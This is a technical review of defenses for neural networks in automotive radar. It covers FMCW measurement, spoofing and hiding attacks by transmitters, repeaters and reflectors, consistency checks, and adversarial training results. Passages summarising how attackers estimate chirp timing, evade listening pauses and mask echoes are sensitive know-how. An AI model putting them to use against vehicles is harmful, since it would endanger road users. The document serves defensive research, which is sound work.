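# Defenses for deep radar models: adversarial training and physical consistency checks

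## How automotive radar measures objects and how attackers create or hide them

Automotive radar finds vehicles, people and obstacles by sending out radio waves and measuring the echoes. Current units work at millimetre wavelengths, mostly between 76 and 81 GHz, and carmakers rely on them for emergency braking, blind-spot detection and lane-change assistance. Radar works in fog and darkness, and unlike a camera it can measure an object's speed from a single snapshot. Neural networks are increasingly used in later processing to group echoes into objects and classify each object as, for example, a car, a cyclist or a drinks can that is safe to drive over.

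A radar treats any signal of the right form as an echo, whoever sent it. An attacker can therefore add echoes of nonexistent objects, hide real objects, or alter the data that reaches the neural network. Researchers have developed two families of defense. Adversarial training includes altered inputs in the network's training so that it makes fewer errors on similar inputs on the road. Physical consistency checks compare the radar's measurements with one another and reject a detection if no real object could have produced that combination. Both defenses depend on how the radar makes its measurements.

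### Distance, velocity and bearing

The standard design is the frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar. It transmits a chirp, a signal whose frequency climbs at a constant rate $S$. An echo from distance $d$ comes back after $2d/c$ seconds, where $c$ is the speed of light, and by then the outgoing chirp has climbed further. The radar mixes the two signals and measures the gap between their frequencies, the beat frequency $f_b$:

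$$f_b = \frac{2Sd}{c}, \qquad d = \frac{c\,f_b}{2S}$$

Several objects produce several beats. A Fourier transform splits the signal into its component frequencies, which separates the beats if the objects' distances differ by at least $c/(2B)$, where $B$ is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies that the chirp covers. This minimum difference, called the range resolution, is $3\times10^8/(2\times10^9) = 0.15$ m for a 77 GHz radar with 1 GHz of bandwidth.

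A single chirp is too short to show motion, so velocity comes from comparing many. The radar sends a series of identical chirps, usually 256 according to Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023), in *MadRadar*, and processes the series as one frame. Between two chirps an object moves a fraction of a millimetre. That hardly touches the beat frequency, but it does shift the echo's phase, the point that the wave has reached in its cycle, because the whole wavelength $\lambda$ is only 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. For a speed $v$ along the line of sight and a chirp period $T_c$, the phase changes from chirp to chirp by

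$$\Delta\phi = \frac{4\pi v T_c}{\lambda}, \qquad v = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta\phi}{4\pi T_c}$$

A second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps, gives the Doppler velocity. Its resolution is $\lambda/(2T)$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $T$ is the length of the frame. For a 3.9 mm wavelength and a 20 ms frame, the resolution is $0.0039/0.04$, or about 0.1 m/s.

If 256 chirps fill the 20 ms frame without pauses, each lasts 78 microseconds and rises by 12.8 MHz per microsecond. The echo of a car 50 m ahead arrives after 333 nanoseconds and produces a beat frequency of about 4.3 MHz. If the car approaches at 1 m/s, the echo's phase shifts by about 14 degrees per chirp, while the distance shrinks by only 2 cm over the entire frame, far less than the radar can resolve. The radar therefore measures distance and Doppler velocity in effect separately, one from frequency and the other from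 phase. For a real object, the Doppler velocity must also match the range rate, which is the speed computed from the change in distance between frames. Much consistency checking is based on this requirement.

Because phase repeats after every full turn, the radar can only measure velocities unambiguously up to $\lambda/(4T_c)$ in either direction. In the example the limit is about 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h. A car that approaches faster shows up with the wrong velocity, so a consistency check that ignored this ambiguity would reject ordinary traffic. Commercial sensors modify the chirp sequence to resolve it, as did the sensor that Ulrich, Gläser and Timm (2020) used for their classifier in *DEEPREFLECS*. Resolution also varies considerably between sensors, so a tolerance tuned on one radar may not suit another. The recordings in the *CARRADA Dataset* (2020), for example, have a resolution of 0.20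 m in range and 0.42 m/s in velocity.

Bearing comes from the antennas. An echo from angle $\theta$ reaches neighbouring antennas, a distance $h$ apart, with a phase difference of $2\pi h\sin\theta/\lambda$. Most automotive radars have several transmitting and several receiving antennas, and each pair acts as one element of a larger virtual array, an arrangement known as MIMO (multiple input, multiple output). *MIMO-SAR* (2021) gives the angular resolution as

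$$\theta_{res} = \frac{\lambda}{N_{Tx}N_{Rx}\,h\cos\theta}$$

where $N_{Tx}$ and $N_{Rx}$ count the transmitters and receivers. Three transmitters and four receivers at half-wavelength spacing can separate two objects straight ahead if they lie about 9.5 degrees apart. At 50 m that is more than 8 m sideways, against 15 cm in depth. Larger arrays do much better, but on a small radar bearing is by far the coarsest coordinate, and a check that relies on it has to tolerate a lot.

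The radar also measures how strong each echo is. Correcting this strength for distance gives the object's radar cross-section (RCS), an area that expresses how strongly the object reflects. RCS is usually given in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm).

### From the echo to the network's verdict

The two Fourier transforms turn each frame into a range-Doppler map, a grid of echo strength by distance and velocity. Most of the grid holds noise. A CFAR detector (for constant false alarm rate) picks out the rest: for each cell it estimates the noise $\hat\mu$ from the surrounding cells and reports a detection if the cell's power $E$ satisfies

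$$\frac{E}{\hat\mu} > \tau$$

with a threshold $\tau$ that fixes how often noise alone triggers a detection. The noise estimate is a weak spot. In the common version, which averages the neighbouring cells, Hunt and colleagues note that detection becomes much less likely in heavy clutter or when two objects lie close together. A faint target beside a bright one can disappear with no attacker anywhere near.

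The radar computes a bearing for each surviving peak. This produces a point cloud, a list of detections with distance, bearing, Doppler velocity and strength. A clustering step groups points that belong together and drops isolated ones, many of which come from noise or multipath. Multipath echoes bounce off a second surface, such as a guard rail, and create ghost detections where there is no object. A tracker then predicts where each known object should be in the next frame and assigns new points to it.

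Neural networks enter this chain at different stages. Some take the whole range-Doppler map as input, while others take only points. The classifier that Ulrich and colleagues built at Bosch is one of the latter. It has just 1,284 parameters and receives two position coordinates, the RCS, the distance and the radial velocity for each reflection. On test-track recordings with no attack, it classified 93.4% of samples correctly, but only 71.4% of those showing cyclists. Any defense therefore starts from a model that already makes errors, and this one makes them more often on cyclists, who are especially vulnerable in a collision.

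How much a point-based network loses by discarding most of the radar map is less clear than engineers long assumed. In *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds*, Alsharif, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the CFAR threshold to control what share of the map's cells survived. When at least 3.6% survived, a network given points enriched with detail from the neighbouring spectrum consistently outperformed one given the same surviving cells as a sparse map. Most of the map is therefore dispensable for recognizing objects, but it may be needed for recognizing attacks, because a crude interfering signal would leave traces in the discarded background, which later processing cannot recover.

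A defense can act at almost any of these stages:

- At the transmitter, the radar can vary its chirps so that an outsider's imitation no longer fits.
- On the spectrum, a learned model can flag unusual patterns. Stelzer, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Doppler RaDAR Single-Frame Anomaly Detection and Consistency Assessment*, did this for a 24 GHz speed sensor on trains, with a network that predicts the spectrum to expect at each speed; they tested it on synthetic disturbances and not against an attacker.
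- In the point cloud, a check can compare distance, velocity and RCS.
- In the tracker, it can ask whether a detection fits the preceding frames, and a vehicle with several radars can compare what they report.
- In the network, adversarial training changes the parameters themselves.

Alsharif and colleagues note that most imaging radars output only a point cloud that has already been through proprietary filtering. According to *DRaGAN* (2026), most public automotive datasets also store radar only as sparse points to save memory, and some of the denser ones include only a single forward-facing sensor, although real vehicles have radars on all sides. Researchers therefore have few recordings for testing checks on raw spectra or on agreement between radars.

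### Four kinds of attacker

Attackers differ in what they can physically do, and this decides which measurements they control.

| Attacker | Distance and Doppler velocity | Echo strength | Bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent transmitter | Both, if its timing matches the radar's | Yes, through its power | Normally its own direction |
| Repeater | Both, relative to its own position and motion | Yes, through its amplification | Normally its own direction |
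| Reflector or absorber | Mostly those of the object that carries it | Yes, but fixed in advance | Mostly that of the object |
| Digital alteration | Any value | Any value | Any value |

An independent transmitter generates an imitation of the radar's signal. The timing of the imitation sets the false object's apparent distance, and its phase from chirp to chirp sets the apparent velocity. The imitation has to be precise because an FMCW radar receives only a thin slice of the spectrum at any instant, so a random signal seldom looks like an object. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (Graff and Humphreys, 2023) lists eight signal properties that an attacker has to estimate, including the slope, start time and starting frequency of the chirps. An error of 20 nanoseconds in the start of the frame moves the false object by 3 m.

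Early demonstrations gave the attacker the radar's settings in advance, but Hunt and colleagues estimated them from six observed frames. They placed 90% of their false objects within 1.09 m and 0.12 m/s of the intended values. In the worked example, these errors equal about seven range cells and just over one velocity cell. The distance error matters less if it stays constant, because a false object that is consistently a metre off still moves like a car.

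A repeater picks up the radar's own signal, alters it and sends it back, so it doesn't have to imitate the waveform and any coding in it survives. In *mmSpoof*, Vennam, Jain and colleagues built a repeater that sets a phantom object's apparent distance, velocity and signal strength, and demonstrated it against a commercial 24 GHz radar at up to 100 m. Its signal stops when the radar pauses to listen for intruders, so listening doesn't reveal it. It can also place phantoms nearer than itself, which a device that only delays the signal cannot do. Defenses that vary the chirps are much more effective against an independent transmitter than against a repeater, so a result against one is little evidence about the other.

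Both devices have trouble faking bearing, because their signals arrive from wherever the devices are. Some attacks overcome this limit. *Who is in Control?* (2020) assumes several attackers at the roadside. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) list false bearings among the demonstrated effects but add that these require precise control.

Attackers can use passive objects, which need no electronics. Foils, absorbing sheets and patterned surfaces change how much energy returns to the radar. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes engineered tags that also distort the apparent distance, speed or angle. A patch cannot change its effect while moving, and its maker has to design it for one purpose, one radar configuration and one setting. But an ordinary reflector or absorber is physically attached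 to a real object, so its distance and Doppler velocity change together as physics requires, and motion checks find no inconsistency.

Digital alteration means changing the numbers that enter the network, whether they form a range-Doppler map or a list of points. In practice this requires access to the vehicle's computer, which the threat model of *Who is in Control?* rules out. Researchers study it anyway because it is easy to simulate and gives an upper bound on the harm an attack could do, since an attacker free to choose every number can pick the small change that harms the network most. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations, and they may not survive as radio signals. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), on military radar, criticizes perturbations designed purely as static data, because a real signal must first pass through the antenna electronics and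 a processing chain that depends on exact phase.

Digital experiments can also make a system look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited recorded radar points and fed them to networks that combine camera and radar. Deleting 70% of the points lowered the average precision of one object detector, CRN, from 0.575 to 0.559, and distance errors of 200% lowered it to 0.530. The drops were small because these networks rely heavily on the camera, and many keep only the radar points that match an object already found in the image. The edits were also generic, made without knowledge of the network's parameters. The experiment shows that radar had little influence on those systems' output, so it is not evidence that a vehicle that brakes on radar alone would be robust.

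### Phantoms, displaced targets and removals

Separately from the four capabilities, attacks differ in what the attacker wants the radar to report. A phantom target is a detection where no such object exists. A removal attack makes the radar or its network miss a real object. A displaced target combines the two, so that a real object disappears from its true position and a false one appears elsewhere. Han and colleagues distinguish all three from jamming, which overwhelms the radar with noise without aiming for a particular result. Vennam and colleagues consider jamming easy to notice because the sensor plainly fails.

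Komissarov (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used one transmitter to create phantom objects whose distance and velocity stayed consistent with each other as they braked or accelerated. But a phantom at least has a distance, velocity, signal strength and history that a defender can check.

Attackers can hide an object either from the CFAR detector or from the neural network that processes its detections. Interference around a real echo raises the CFAR detector's noise estimate until the echo no longer stands out, and *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports that hiding objects with noise was easy on the radars it tested. In the second kind of attack, the detections survive but the network misinterprets them. Han and colleagues describe steel-foil tiles that hide a car from neural-network detectors in this way but may fail against conventional ones.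 A consistency check that only filters detections cannot restore the hidden object in either case. The defender has to look for signs that an object is missing, such as a track that breaks off, a rise in noise or another sensor that still detects the object, or make the network harder to fool. Adversarial training is most clearly useful against the second kind of attack. It can help against the first only if the network receives the radar map from before the CFAR threshold is applied.

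Fooling the radar for one frame does not necessarily cause an accident. According to the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a phantom object has to appear close to the vehicle, displacing a target requires a continuous series of false signals, and removing one requires a strong signal, which weakens with the attacker's distance. The tracker discards a detection that appears only once, but it is designed to bridge short gaps, so an attack that succeeds in most frames can look uninterrupted.

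### What a check gets wrong, and what it costs

A consistency check boils down to a number and a limit. The number $r$ expresses how far two measurements disagree, say a Doppler velocity and the range rate. The limit $g$, the gate, is the largest disagreement that the check accepts. Two errors follow:

$$P(r \le g \mid \text{attack}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(r > g \mid \text{genuine target})$$

The left-hand probability is the share of attacks the check accepts, and the right-hand one is its false rejection rate, the share of genuine targets it discards. Real measurements are noisy, so $r$ is never exactly zero for a genuine target, and a tighter gate accepts fewer attacks but discards more real cars and pedestrians. A detection rate is close to meaningless without the false rejection rate, because a check could detect every phantom by rejecting all targets.

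Because attacks are rare, even a low false rejection rate can discard far more real detections than phantoms. Suppose that one detection in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and that a check stops 99% of phantoms but also discards 1% of genuine detections. It then discards about a thousand real detections for every phantom it removes. Most of these losses are harmless if they are scattered, since the tracker fills the gaps, but repeated losses of the same faint target are harmful. Rejection rates reported per detection, per frame and per track are also not interchangeable. For example, if frames were independent, a 1% chance of loss per frame would mean a nearly 10% chance of at least one loss in ten frames.

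In adversarial training, the designer chooses a perturbation set, the input changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make, and trains the network to withstand them. Han and colleagues warn that this adds computation and may lower accuracy on normal samples. They also observe that most papers on such systems discuss countermeasures without detailed designs or thorough evaluation.

The value of either kind of defense depends on what it assumes about the attacker or about genuine objects, and on whether an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs the attack around it, can satisfy that assumption. It also depends on how many real targets and how much accuracy the defense loses, and how much computation or hardware it adds. Published tests often omit the adaptive attacker. *AD2* (2026), a detector for attacks on driving cameras, assumes in its evaluation that attackers do not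 know the detector exists, and explicitly leaves adaptive attackers to future work. This omission is harder to justify for radar, because Komissarov had already built phantoms whose distance and velocity agree.

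## Training radar networks on attacked and corrupted data

In adversarial training, a program alters each radar input so that the current network gets it wrong, adjusts the network to get the altered input right, and repeats this thousands of times. Data augmentation is simpler because it adds random noise, time shifts or gaps to the training data without searching for the most harmful changes. Neither method makes the network slower in use, since both change only its parameter values. How well they protect the network depends on whether the changes in the training data resemble what an attacker can send.

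### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training searches for parameters $\theta$ that keep a network's average error low. Adversarial training searches for parameters that keep the error low even after the worst change an attacker could make. Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, write this in its standard form, which comes from research on images:

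$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as a range-Doppler map, $y$ is its correct label, and the loss $L$ grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training data $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximum finds the most harmful change $\delta$ in the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, and the outer minimum finds the parameters that minimize the resulting loss.

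Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training programs approximate it. One training step runs like this:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled inputs and gives each one a small random starting change $\delta_0$ within $\mathcal{S}$.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every cell of a range-Doppler map, the sign of the gradient shows whether a higher or a lower value would increase the network's error.
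3. It moves every cell by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the harmful direction and projects the result back onto the perturbation set:
$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\big)$$
4. After $K$ repetitions of steps 2 and 3, it holds the altered inputs fixed and updates the weights with a learning rate $\eta$:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x+\delta_K,\,y)$$

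If a change falls outside the set $\mathcal{S}$, the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ replaces it with the nearest change inside the set. In the most common set, no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, so the projection clips each change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Researchers call this multi-step attack projected gradient descent (PGD), even though it increases the loss.

The single-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes each input value by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss: $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L$. For very small changes this is the best possible attack. The loss is then almost linear, so $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for input value $i$. If no $\delta_i$ can exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, the largest possible increase is $\varepsilon\sum_i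 |g_i|$, which FGSM achieves. This sum has one term for each input value, and a radar spectrogram of 128 by 128 cells with a real and an imaginary part has 32,768 values, so a tiny change in each can add up to a large change in the output.

The loss curves over larger distances, so a single jump may miss the worst point. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction. Guesmi and Alouani trained with $\varepsilon = 0.002$, $\alpha = 0.0005$ and 20 steps. A value that starts unchanged and keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four steps, and the other sixteen let it turn back if the gradient changes sign. Each weight update takes 21 gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training and two in FGSM training. However, FGSM training has a known failure in which the network may learn to withstand the single jump while a multi-step attack within the same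 limit still defeats it.

*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) studies five networks that classify synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are radar images of the ground made from aircraft or satellites. On images of military vehicles, undefended ResNet-type networks lost far more accuracy to multi-step attacks than to FGSM, but the gap was small after PGD training.

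The order was reversed on the ultra-wideband radar that Guesmi and Alouani tested. At a perturbation limit of 0.002, FGSM fooled the undefended network on 93% of signals and PGD on 87%. PGD could have reached the same altered signals as FGSM, so its settings were probably poor. They also used PGD in training, where a weak inner attack gives the network less protection than would be expected from the formula.

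### Which changes can arrive through the antenna

The usual perturbation set is a box around the input:

$$\mathcal{S}_{box} = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

The $\varepsilon$ bound on perturbations comes from image research, where a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the change invisible to people. Nobody looks at range-Doppler maps in a moving car, so visibility hardly matters. A radar attacker has to work within limits of power, timing and position.

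Compare the box with what false echoes do. If $X$ is the complex range-Doppler map, before the radar takes magnitudes, $M$ false echoes turn it into

$$X'(r,v) = X(r,v) + \sum_{k=1}^{M} a_k e^{j\phi_k}\,h(r-r_k,\,v-v_k)$$

where $h$ is the pattern that one echo leaves in the map, a peak a few cells wide. Each false echo has four free numbers: its distance $r_k$, velocity $v_k$, amplitude $a_k$ and phase $\phi_k$. Five false echoes therefore have 20 free numbers, while a box around a map of 256 by 128 cells has 32,768. The amplitude, on the other hand, can go far outside the box. A false echo 30 dB above the noise raises the power in its cell about a thousandfold. The box thus contains a vast number of changes that no realistic attacker can send, and it leaves out the most obvious one that an attacker can.

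Lowering a cell's value is harder than raising it. To cancel a real echo, an attacker would have to send a copy of equal strength and opposite phase. A phase error of 60 degrees leaves a signal as strong as the original echo, and at 77 GHz a path error of 0.65 mm is enough to cause it. Empty cells contain mostly the receiver's own noise, which no outside signal can reliably reduce. The box set still allows the attacker to lower the values of both kinds of cell at will.

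| Change in the network's input | How it could arrive by radio | What a realistic perturbation set should allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Added peaks or points | False echoes from a transmitter or repeater | A few objects, usually at the device's bearing, as strong as its power permits |
| Shifted points | A false echo while something suppresses the real one | Large changes in distance and Doppler velocity, made together |
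| Deleted points | Added noise, or an absorber on the object | Noise also alters the neighbouring cells |
| Altered echo strength | A reflector, an absorber or an added echo at the same distance | With a reflector or absorber, the change moves with the object |
| Small independent changes in every cell | A transmission matched to the chirps in timing and phase | Timing errors and limited power |

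The numbers for such a set could come from the measured accuracy of real attacks. Hunt and colleagues, for example, measured how precisely their transmitter placed false objects in distance and velocity. None of the training studies discussed below built such a set.

Some digital attacks don't correspond to any radio signal. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that recognize hand gestures from sequences of 50 range-Doppler frames. Many gestures are shorter than that, so the software fills the gap with copies of a typical frame. The researchers could change the network's answer by altering only these filler frames. A transmitter can't alter them, because the software adds them after the radar receives the signal. An attacker would need access to the data before it reaches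 the network, which is plausible for a smart-home server but much less plausible for a car.

Timing is the main obstacle for cell-by-cell changes, and Guesmi and Alouani measured its effect. Their ultra-wideband radar, unlike an FMCW radar, sends pulses lasting nanoseconds, and the network reads the returning waveform directly. When they shifted the PGD noise by a random delay relative to the echo, its success rate at an amplitude limit of 0.002 fell from 87% to 1%. They then computed noise that stays within the radar's frequency band and works on most signals, whatever its delay. This noise succeeded on 84% of signals, but at a limit of 0.05. The attack therefore still worked under realistic conditions, but needed 25 times the amplitude, or 28 dB more. A defender who trains against weak, perfectly timed noise is preparing for an attack that fails in practice and is much weaker than the one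 that works.

Mistimed attacks can still fool a classifier. In communications research, Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024) simulated misaligned and intermittent attacks on neural networks that identify the type of a radio signal. The attacks reduced accuracy significantly (*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*).

Point clouds need a different perturbation set, because an attacker can add or remove points as well as move them. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) includes both kinds of attack on general 3D shapes. *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs* (2020) objects that most such attacks alter many points without considering how hard that would be in practice, and the same objection may apply to automotive radar. In *Adversarial Attack on Automotive Radar Point Cloud Classifiers*, Hadad, Stainvas and Bilik (2025) built a classifier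 for points collected over a few frames of recorded radar data, along with an attack tailored to it. Changes too small to distinguish degraded the classifier dramatically, although a transmitter may not be able to produce them. The study shows that automotive point-cloud classifiers need protection and calls for defenses, but it doesn't test any. It therefore leaves open whether adversarial training would protect these classifiers against an attack recomputed for the defended network, or against other attacks.

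*Towards pedestrian detection in radar point clouds with PointNets* tests four networks on altered radar points and identifies Doppler velocity as the most critical feature for finding pedestrians. Transmitters and repeaters can both fake this feature. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, found a similar dependence in networks that recognize human activities. When they shifted the recording of a person picking up an object away from zero velocity, both networks classified the person as walking with high confidence. A designer could train a network on shifted velocities until it stops relying on velocity, but it would then lose real evidence that someone is walking. A network trained to ignore every feature an attacker can fake would have little evidence left to use.

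### Accuracy on the attack used in training

Czerkawski and colleagues report the fullest results. They used 1,752 FMCW recordings of six activities, including walking, falling and drinking, and turned each into a micro-Doppler spectrogram, a chart of how the velocities of a moving body change over time. They trained two convolutional networks, a larger Model A and a smaller Model B, in four ways: on ordinary data, PGD attacks, time-shifted data, and attacks and time shifts together. The attack used 20 steps and could change each value by up to 0.1. In a separate test, they shifted each spectrogram by up to 20 time steps, roughly 80 to 160 ms, and counted the worst result.

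| Training | A: clean | A: attacked | A: time-shifted | B: clean | B: attacked | B: time-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 0% | 76% | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| Adversarial | 79% | 20% | 58% | 84% | 40% | 78% |
| Time shifts | 91% | 4% | 84% | 78% | 0% | 70% |
| Both | 90% | 32% | 81% | 84% | 35% | 74% |

Without a defense, the attack succeeded on every test sample. Adversarial training clearly helped, but the defended networks still classified at most 40% of attacked recordings correctly. When Czerkawski and colleagues trained on attacks alone, accuracy on clean data fell by five to seven points. Adding time shifts removed this loss for Model A and improved its accuracy under attack, but did not improve clean accuracy for the smaller Model B. They suggest that Model B did worse with time shifts because of its limited capacity. The test set held about 440 recordings, so each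 clean accuracy figure is uncertain by roughly plus or minus three points, and the study trained only one network per combination.

Adversarial training on its own also lowered Model A's accuracy on time-shifted data from 76% to 58%. Protecting a model against one kind of change can therefore make it less accurate under another, even one as harmless as a recording that starts a moment later.

Czerkawski and colleagues computed the attacks in the table separately for each trained network, including the defended ones. They also tested each network on attacks made for the other architecture. Model A with both kinds of training classified between 69% and 86% of samples correctly under these transferred attacks, depending on how the other network was trained, compared with 32% under the attack made for it. Reporting only the transferred attacks would have made the defended network's accuracy look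 more than twice as high. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler also found that attacks on communications signals weakened when transferred, even between networks that had the same design and differed only in the random seed of their training.

The attack in these experiments digitally altered the real and imaginary parts of the spectrogram, and nobody tried to produce those changes by radio. The transfer test changed only the architecture and kept the same attack method and limit of 0.1, so it does not show how the networks would handle false echoes. The accuracy figures also do not show whether adversarial training reduces accuracy more on faint targets than on strong ones.

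### Stronger and unfamiliar attacks

The training objective covers only perturbations inside the chosen set. Guesmi and Alouani tested the defense outside that set, using recordings they made of cars, pedestrians, cyclists and trams over three months on a university campus. Their small network classified 99.3% of 294 test signals correctly, and its clean accuracy was still 99% after adversarial training at the 0.002 limit. The training weakened their delay-resistant noise at low amplitude, but louder noise practically bypassed the defense. Noise that the attacker broadcast continuously, instead of in one short burst per signal, also got past it. Guesmi and Alouani plot these results but don't state the accuracies. They warn that training at higher noise levels may reduce clean accuracy, but they did not measure the reduction.

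They do not state whether they recomputed the noise for the defended network. If they didn't, an attacker who did would probably have more success. They designed the noise for real transmission and report that it worked at different distances when its power was raised to compensate, but failed without a clear line of sight. The accuracy figures, however, appear to come from adding noise to recorded signals. The experiment does test transfer in one useful sense, because the network was trained on noise fitted to each signal and then tested on a single noise pattern meant for all of them. The network failed that test once the noise became strong enough.

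The 2025 comparison of SAR networks shows the same weakness as the ultra-wideband result. It trained networks on attacks limited to 1/255 of the pixel range. At that limit, networks that the attacks had previously defeated classified 70–90% of attacked vehicle images correctly, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. At 3/255, the protection had almost completely disappeared. The attacks digitally altered finished images, so the percentages don't carry over to cars.

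In *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models*, a network trained only on PGD also resisted several other attack algorithms well, provided that they obeyed the same limit on each pixel. Against attacks with a limit on the total size of the change, the ResNet networks withstood FGSM but remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Training thus transferred well between algorithms that search the same perturbation set, but much less reliably to a different set. False echoes in a range-Doppler map are a different set from small changes in every cell, and nothing in the results so far suggests that training on one protects against the other.

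One possible response is to train for several attack strengths. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler argue that conventional adversarial training prepares a classifier for one attack setting and helps little in others. They trained several classifiers, each at a different attack strength, and added a network that estimates the current attack's strength, which may be zero, and picks the matching classifier. This raised accuracy by 30–50% over conventional adversarial training, including when the attacker knew the classifier. But the estimator is also a neural network, and an attacker who could make it choose the wrong classifier would undo much of the gain. The result also comes from communications signals and box-type noise, so the design is worth trying on radar, but the result does not show that it works there.

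The computation required for adversarial training limits how many settings a designer can include. Zhou, Wu and colleagues, who studied combined camera and radar networks, describe the training as computationally demanding and note that the trained model can still fail against new attack methods. Their experiment tested undefended networks, so it did not measure how much adversarial training would help a camera-radar system. The SAR study reduced the computation by starting from a network already trained on the ordinary task and by using ten attack steps instead of twenty.

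### Noise, gaps and time shifts

Augmentation prepares a network for changes that occur without an attacker, such as a dropped frame or a noisy receiver. The difference from adversarial training lies in what the designer wants to improve. For a collection $C$ of natural corruptions, the goal is a low average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\in C}\big[L(\theta,\,c(x),\,y)\big] \quad\text{as opposed to}\quad \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

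Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack because it almost never points in the harmful direction. Suppose each of $d$ input values changes by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to value $i$. The typical effect on the loss is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, while an attack that chooses each sign to increase the loss has an effect of $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. If all the gradients are of similar size, the attack is $\sqrt{d}$ times as effective, or about 181 times for a spectrogram with 32,768 values. Real gradients are uneven and the loss is not linear, so the actual ratio is smaller but still large.

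Czerkawski and colleagues added random noise as strong as the signal itself to the network input during standard training, but the undefended networks still got 0% of attacked samples right. In the ultra-wideband experiments, white noise at a limit of 0.02 fooled the network on 17% of signals, while attack noise of the same length and amplitude fooled it on more than 54%. A network that copes with noisy conditions may therefore have no protection against an attacker, and testing it with random noise cannot show whether it does.

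In *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the reverse question, whether adversarial training helps in ordinary bad conditions. They used two datasets. One was the public collection of indoor activities that Czerkawski and colleagues had also used. The other showed swimmers, including some who were struggling, recorded with an FMCW radar at 77 GHz, the frequency of car radars. They applied nine corruptions at three to five strengths each, including added white noise, a higher background level, dropped or masked time steps, and a stretched velocity axis. They tried to keep the corruptions realistic, for instance by requiring stretched recordings of walking to stay between 1.0 and 1.6 m/s.

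Their score compares the errors of a network with those of a standard ResNet-18. For corruption $i$ at strengths $l$, with accuracy $A$,

$$CE_i = \frac{\sum_l (1-A_{i,l})}{\sum_l (1-A^{base}_{i,l})}$$

and the mean corruption error averages this over all nine. A value of 0.73 thus means about 27% fewer errors than the standard network, averaged over the corruptions.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Indoor: clean accuracy | Indoor: mean corruption error | Swimming: clean accuracy | Swimming: mean corruption error |
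|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 1.00 | 88.7% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial (PGD, limit 0.1) | 94.8% | 0.73 | 87.2% | 0.78 |
| Image augmentation | 96.9% | 0.80 | 87.5% | 0.99 |
| Time and frequency augmentation | 95.8% | 0.70 | 90.9% | 0.73 |
| All three | 93.8% | 0.79 | 88.4% | 0.68 |

Adversarial training reduced errors on natural corruptions but lowered clean accuracy by one to one and a half points. Time and frequency augmentation, which warps the time axis and blanks out random stretches of time and velocity, did slightly better on corruptions in both datasets with no loss on clean data, and it does not require computing attacks during training. A designer who only wants a network that tolerates noise and missing frames therefore has little reason to use adversarial training. Tests against attackers would have to justify it, but Zhou, Yu and colleagues, who trained with PGD, reported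 no accuracy under attack. Their study therefore provides no evidence about recomputed attacks or transfer to unseen ones. They chose corruptions partly because they consider data-level attacks difficult to carry out on real radars.

The effects varied widely between corruptions, which the averages do not show. Image augmentation changes brightness, contrast, size and sharpness. On the indoor data, it cut errors from a raised background by 80% but increased errors from dropped time steps by 20%. Time and frequency augmentation cut errors from masked time steps by 49% on the indoor data and 82% on the swimming data, but on the swimming data it raised errors from a stronger background by 27%. Both augmentation methods mainly reduced errors from the corruptions they imitated. Adversarial training had a broader effect, lowering errors for all nine corruptions on the swimming data and eight of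 the nine on the indoor data, where errors from masked time steps rose by 17%.

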